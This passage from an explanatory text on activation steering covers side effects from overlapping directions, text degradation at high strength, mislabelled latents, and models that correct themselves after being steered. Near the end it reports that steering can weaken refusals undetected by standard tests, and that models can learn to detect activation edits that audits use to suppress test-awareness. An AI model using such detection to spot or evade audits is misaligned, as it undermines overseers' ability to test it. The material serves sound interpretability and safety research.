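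Researchers looked for a difference in architecture that would explain the results but found no clear pattern. Until the cause is known, developers have to tune and test a method again for every model. The exact percentages for function and task vectors probably don't apply to vectors for traits such as formality, which have a different purpose.

### Why overlap causes side effects

Even a vector that works on every prompt can change something the developer wanted to leave alone. This happened in the earlier formality example, and the size of the change follows from a short derivation. Let w be any other direction of length 1. After a developer adds αv to an activation h, the reading along w is

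(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w)

The reading along w therefore shifts by the same amount, α(v·w), for every activation. In the example, v was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w was (1, 0, 0), so v·w is 0.6. Adding 4v shifts the reading by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, from 3 to 5.4.

Unrelated directions in a real model usually overlap much less. At the typical overlap of about 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B, adding 4v would shift an unrelated reading by about 0.08. A later layer that responds only to readings above 0.5 would not respond to a shift that small. At a strength of 40, the typical shift is about 0.8, and the readings for many unrelated concepts could cross the threshold at once. Side effects can therefore go from negligible to severe as the strength increases.

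If the developer knows which reading she wants to protect, she can remove the overlap from the vector:

v − (v·w)w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.8, 0)

Adding any multiple of this vector leaves the reading along w at 3. To raise formality by 4, she has to add (0, 5, 0), which has length 5 instead of 4. If v and w overlapped by 0.95, she would need a vector of length almost 13. The correction keeps the reading at 3 only at the layer she edits, and later layers may still turn a change in formality into other changes.

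### Side effects in practice

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. One feature fired on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

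The second result could occur because the two directions overlap or because later layers connect the two topics. People who write against abortion may often write against immigration too, and a model learns such patterns to predict text. Measuring the angle between the two directions would help distinguish these explanations. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so some of the problem may come from how the model connects topics.

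Some broad effects were welcome. Amplifying a feature for multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects more widely, using five steering methods, three small open models and 17 datasets. They squared the change in score on each dataset they had not meant to affect, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that gains and losses would not cancel out. For example, changes of 10, −10, 0 and 0 points have an ordinary average of zero, but this measure gives about 7.

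Steering barely changed reasoning, with an average side effect below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed much more, and in the worst case a score fell by 76%. A developer who checked only general knowledge and reasoning would have missed these larger changes.

Steering meant to stop models from contradicting the text they were given also changed their political answers. Gemma 2 2B moved to the left and Llama 3.1 8B moved to the right. Developers therefore can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will go in the same direction in another. Conditional steering, which edits the activations only in selected cases, still caused severe side effects in Llama.

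*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares attempts to suppress stereotypes by steering pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Overall scores did not show this difference.

Some side effects appear only on difficult inputs. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to rely on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had memorised. The models kept their general abilities and still answered well from memory when the prompt gave no information. But they made more mistakes when the prompt contained irrelevant or misleading information. A vector that strengthens reliance on supplied text may do so even when that text is irrelevant or wrong. The study also found that steering can weaken a model's refusals in ways that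 standard tests miss.

One of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested removes the overlap with a behaviour the developer wants to keep, much as in the calculation above. It gave a better balance than most of the others but did not eliminate the side effects.

### Too much strength damages the text

Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so adding a large vector weakens everything else in the stream. The table assumes the added vector is at right angles to the original activation.

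| Length of added vector, relative to the activation | New length before rescaling | Strength of the original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 45% |
| 4 | 4.12 | 24% |

In the last row, the later layers receive the user's question and the sentence so far at about a quarter of their normal strength. The combination may also be unlike anything in the model's training, in which case those layers haven't learned to handle it. Braun lists this as a possible reason strong steering produces incoherent text.

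Anthropic's experiments fit this account. The researchers steered 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured how well Claude answered general-knowledge questions. For every feature, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. At the extremes, the model sometimes became unusable.

Automatic checks can miss the damage from steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings at which no answers failed common tests for repetitive loops and abnormal length, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A developer who relied on those tests could have set the steering strength far too high.

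A single steering strength may also be wrong for many inputs. If one prompt needs a strength of 2 and produces nonsense above 6, while another needs at least 7, no fixed strength works for both. Calibrating each feature separately doesn't solve this, because the same feature may need different strengths for different prompts.

Anthropic suggests multiplying features that are already active instead of adding a constant. Doubling would raise an activation of 3 to 6 and leave 0 unchanged, so this method might produce fewer unnatural combinations. But it could not introduce a concept that was absent, and the study did not test it.

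### A label may describe the cause but not the effect

Anthropic's researchers had chosen features by the text that activated them, not by their effect on the output. The gender-bias feature's label was accurate in that the feature activated on discussions of gender bias, but this was no reason to expect that amplifying it would make the model's answers more or less biased.

A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder determines what steering with it adds. Training doesn't account for how that addition affects the rest of the model. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Arad and colleagues found that latents that score high for describing the input rarely score high for affecting the output. This may help explain why AxBench's latents steered so poorly when researchers chose them by label.

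Increasing the steering strength can also change the kind of effect it has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on statements in which a model says it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. When the latent was amplified to a strength of 500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at 1,000 it made no such statements. Testing only a large increase might therefore have suggested that the latent suppressed disclaimers, even though a small increase might have seemed consistent with the label.

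The Qwen result is tentative because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, in which the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we". The researchers found that another Qwen latent's apparent change in effect was just the text breaking down. They then screened 50 latents for further coherent changes and found none, partly because many of the edits had already damaged the text. The experiments therefore don't show how common such changes are.

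Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that selecting latents better can fix much of this problem. Researchers can rank latents by their measured effect on the output, test several steering strengths, and compare the results with those of random vectors of the same size.

### Other parts can take over

Suppressing a feature may have little effect if other parts of the model can do the same job, as the two circuits in the XOR network could. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three latents in Qwen, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of the three, but when they suppressed all three, it produced sentences with placeholders where the content should have been.

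Part of the difference comes from the size of the edit, because suppressing all three latents moved the activations almost twice as far as suppressing one at the same setting. The researchers therefore also tested random directions that distorted the activations equally. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the choice of directions also mattered. The researchers think the remaining latents compensate when only one is suppressed, but six prompts are limited evidence for this.

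When suppressing one feature has no effect, the model may be using a substitute, which a more accurate vector for that feature would not remove. Suppressing several features together can show whether a substitute exists, but as the recipes show, it can also damage abilities that developers did not mean to change.

### Models that correct themselves or notice the edit

A model can also recover from steering while it is writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering the models towards something unrelated. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities and amplified a latent for body positions, the model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another model scored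 the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. The count includes only corrections that the model announced, not silent returns to the subject. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between models.

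The model might have corrected itself in response to the change in its activations or only to its off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so off-topic text alone can trigger a correction.

It is harder to explain why the model often stayed on the subject after correcting itself, even though steering continued. When the researchers instead supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length, the following text improved about half as much as it did after the model's own corrections, so recent on-topic words explain only part of the recovery. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while setting random latents to zero had no such effect.

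Developers can strengthen or weaken this resistance. Adding an instruction to notice and correct digressions raised the restart rate to 31.7%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not make its corrections more successful. The model may have learned the phrases used in self-correction without getting better at returning to the subject.

A model can learn to detect steering without becoming better at resisting it. McKenzie and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Jack Lindsey suggesting that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes training seven models to do this. The best model detected 95.5% of edits that used concepts absent from that training, with no false alarms on unedited runs. Yet on a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more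 susceptible to steering than before.

Some audits, such as the one of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppress a model's awareness of being tested. If the model can detect the edit, the edit might itself reveal the test. However, the detection rates come from models with special training, so they don't show that Claude noticed the edit.

### What better vectors can and cannot fix

Some side effects would remain even if researchers knew every concept's direction exactly. The earlier toy network stored three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Those directions add up to zero, so whatever vector a developer adds, the changes in the three features' readings also add up to zero. Raising one reading by 4 therefore lowers the sum of the other two by 4.

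This does no harm when the other two features are inactive, because the network turns negative readings into zero. If one of them is active, steering weakens it. Superposition is workable because features are rarely active, and this rarity also limits the side effects of steering, at least at moderate strengths.

The problem also arises in larger spaces. To leave a reading unchanged, a steering vector must be at right angles to that reading's direction. In a space with n dimensions, no nonzero vector can be at right angles to n independent directions. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a developer may be unable to find a fixed vector that changes one concept and leaves all the others unchanged.

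Reading neurons instead of latents doesn't avoid this limit. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which means many of their output vectors must overlap even if every neuron has one clear meaning.

Calculating an edit separately for each token would make it easier to avoid disturbing other concepts. In many sparse autoencoders, only a few dozen latents are active on a typical token, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the model's activations. A program could choose a vector at right angles to those latents' directions and keep it small enough not to activate others. But it would need an accurate list of the active concepts, which sparse autoencoders don't reliably provide.

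SAE-Targeted Steering, which Braun describes in his thesis, uses a dictionary to design better steering vectors. Developers first measure how different vectors change the activations of all the latents, then construct one that should activate the chosen latent and disturb the others as little as possible. This can reduce side effects on concepts in the dictionary, but not on concepts it has missed.

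Steering one concept can change another, even if their directions are at right angles in the steered layer, because the model may infer one from the other. For example, a model writing as a character who opposes abortion may guess that the character also opposes immigration, so changing the first view can change the second. A developer who wants to change only the view on abortion would have to stop the model from making that inference, or correct the view on immigration in a later layer.
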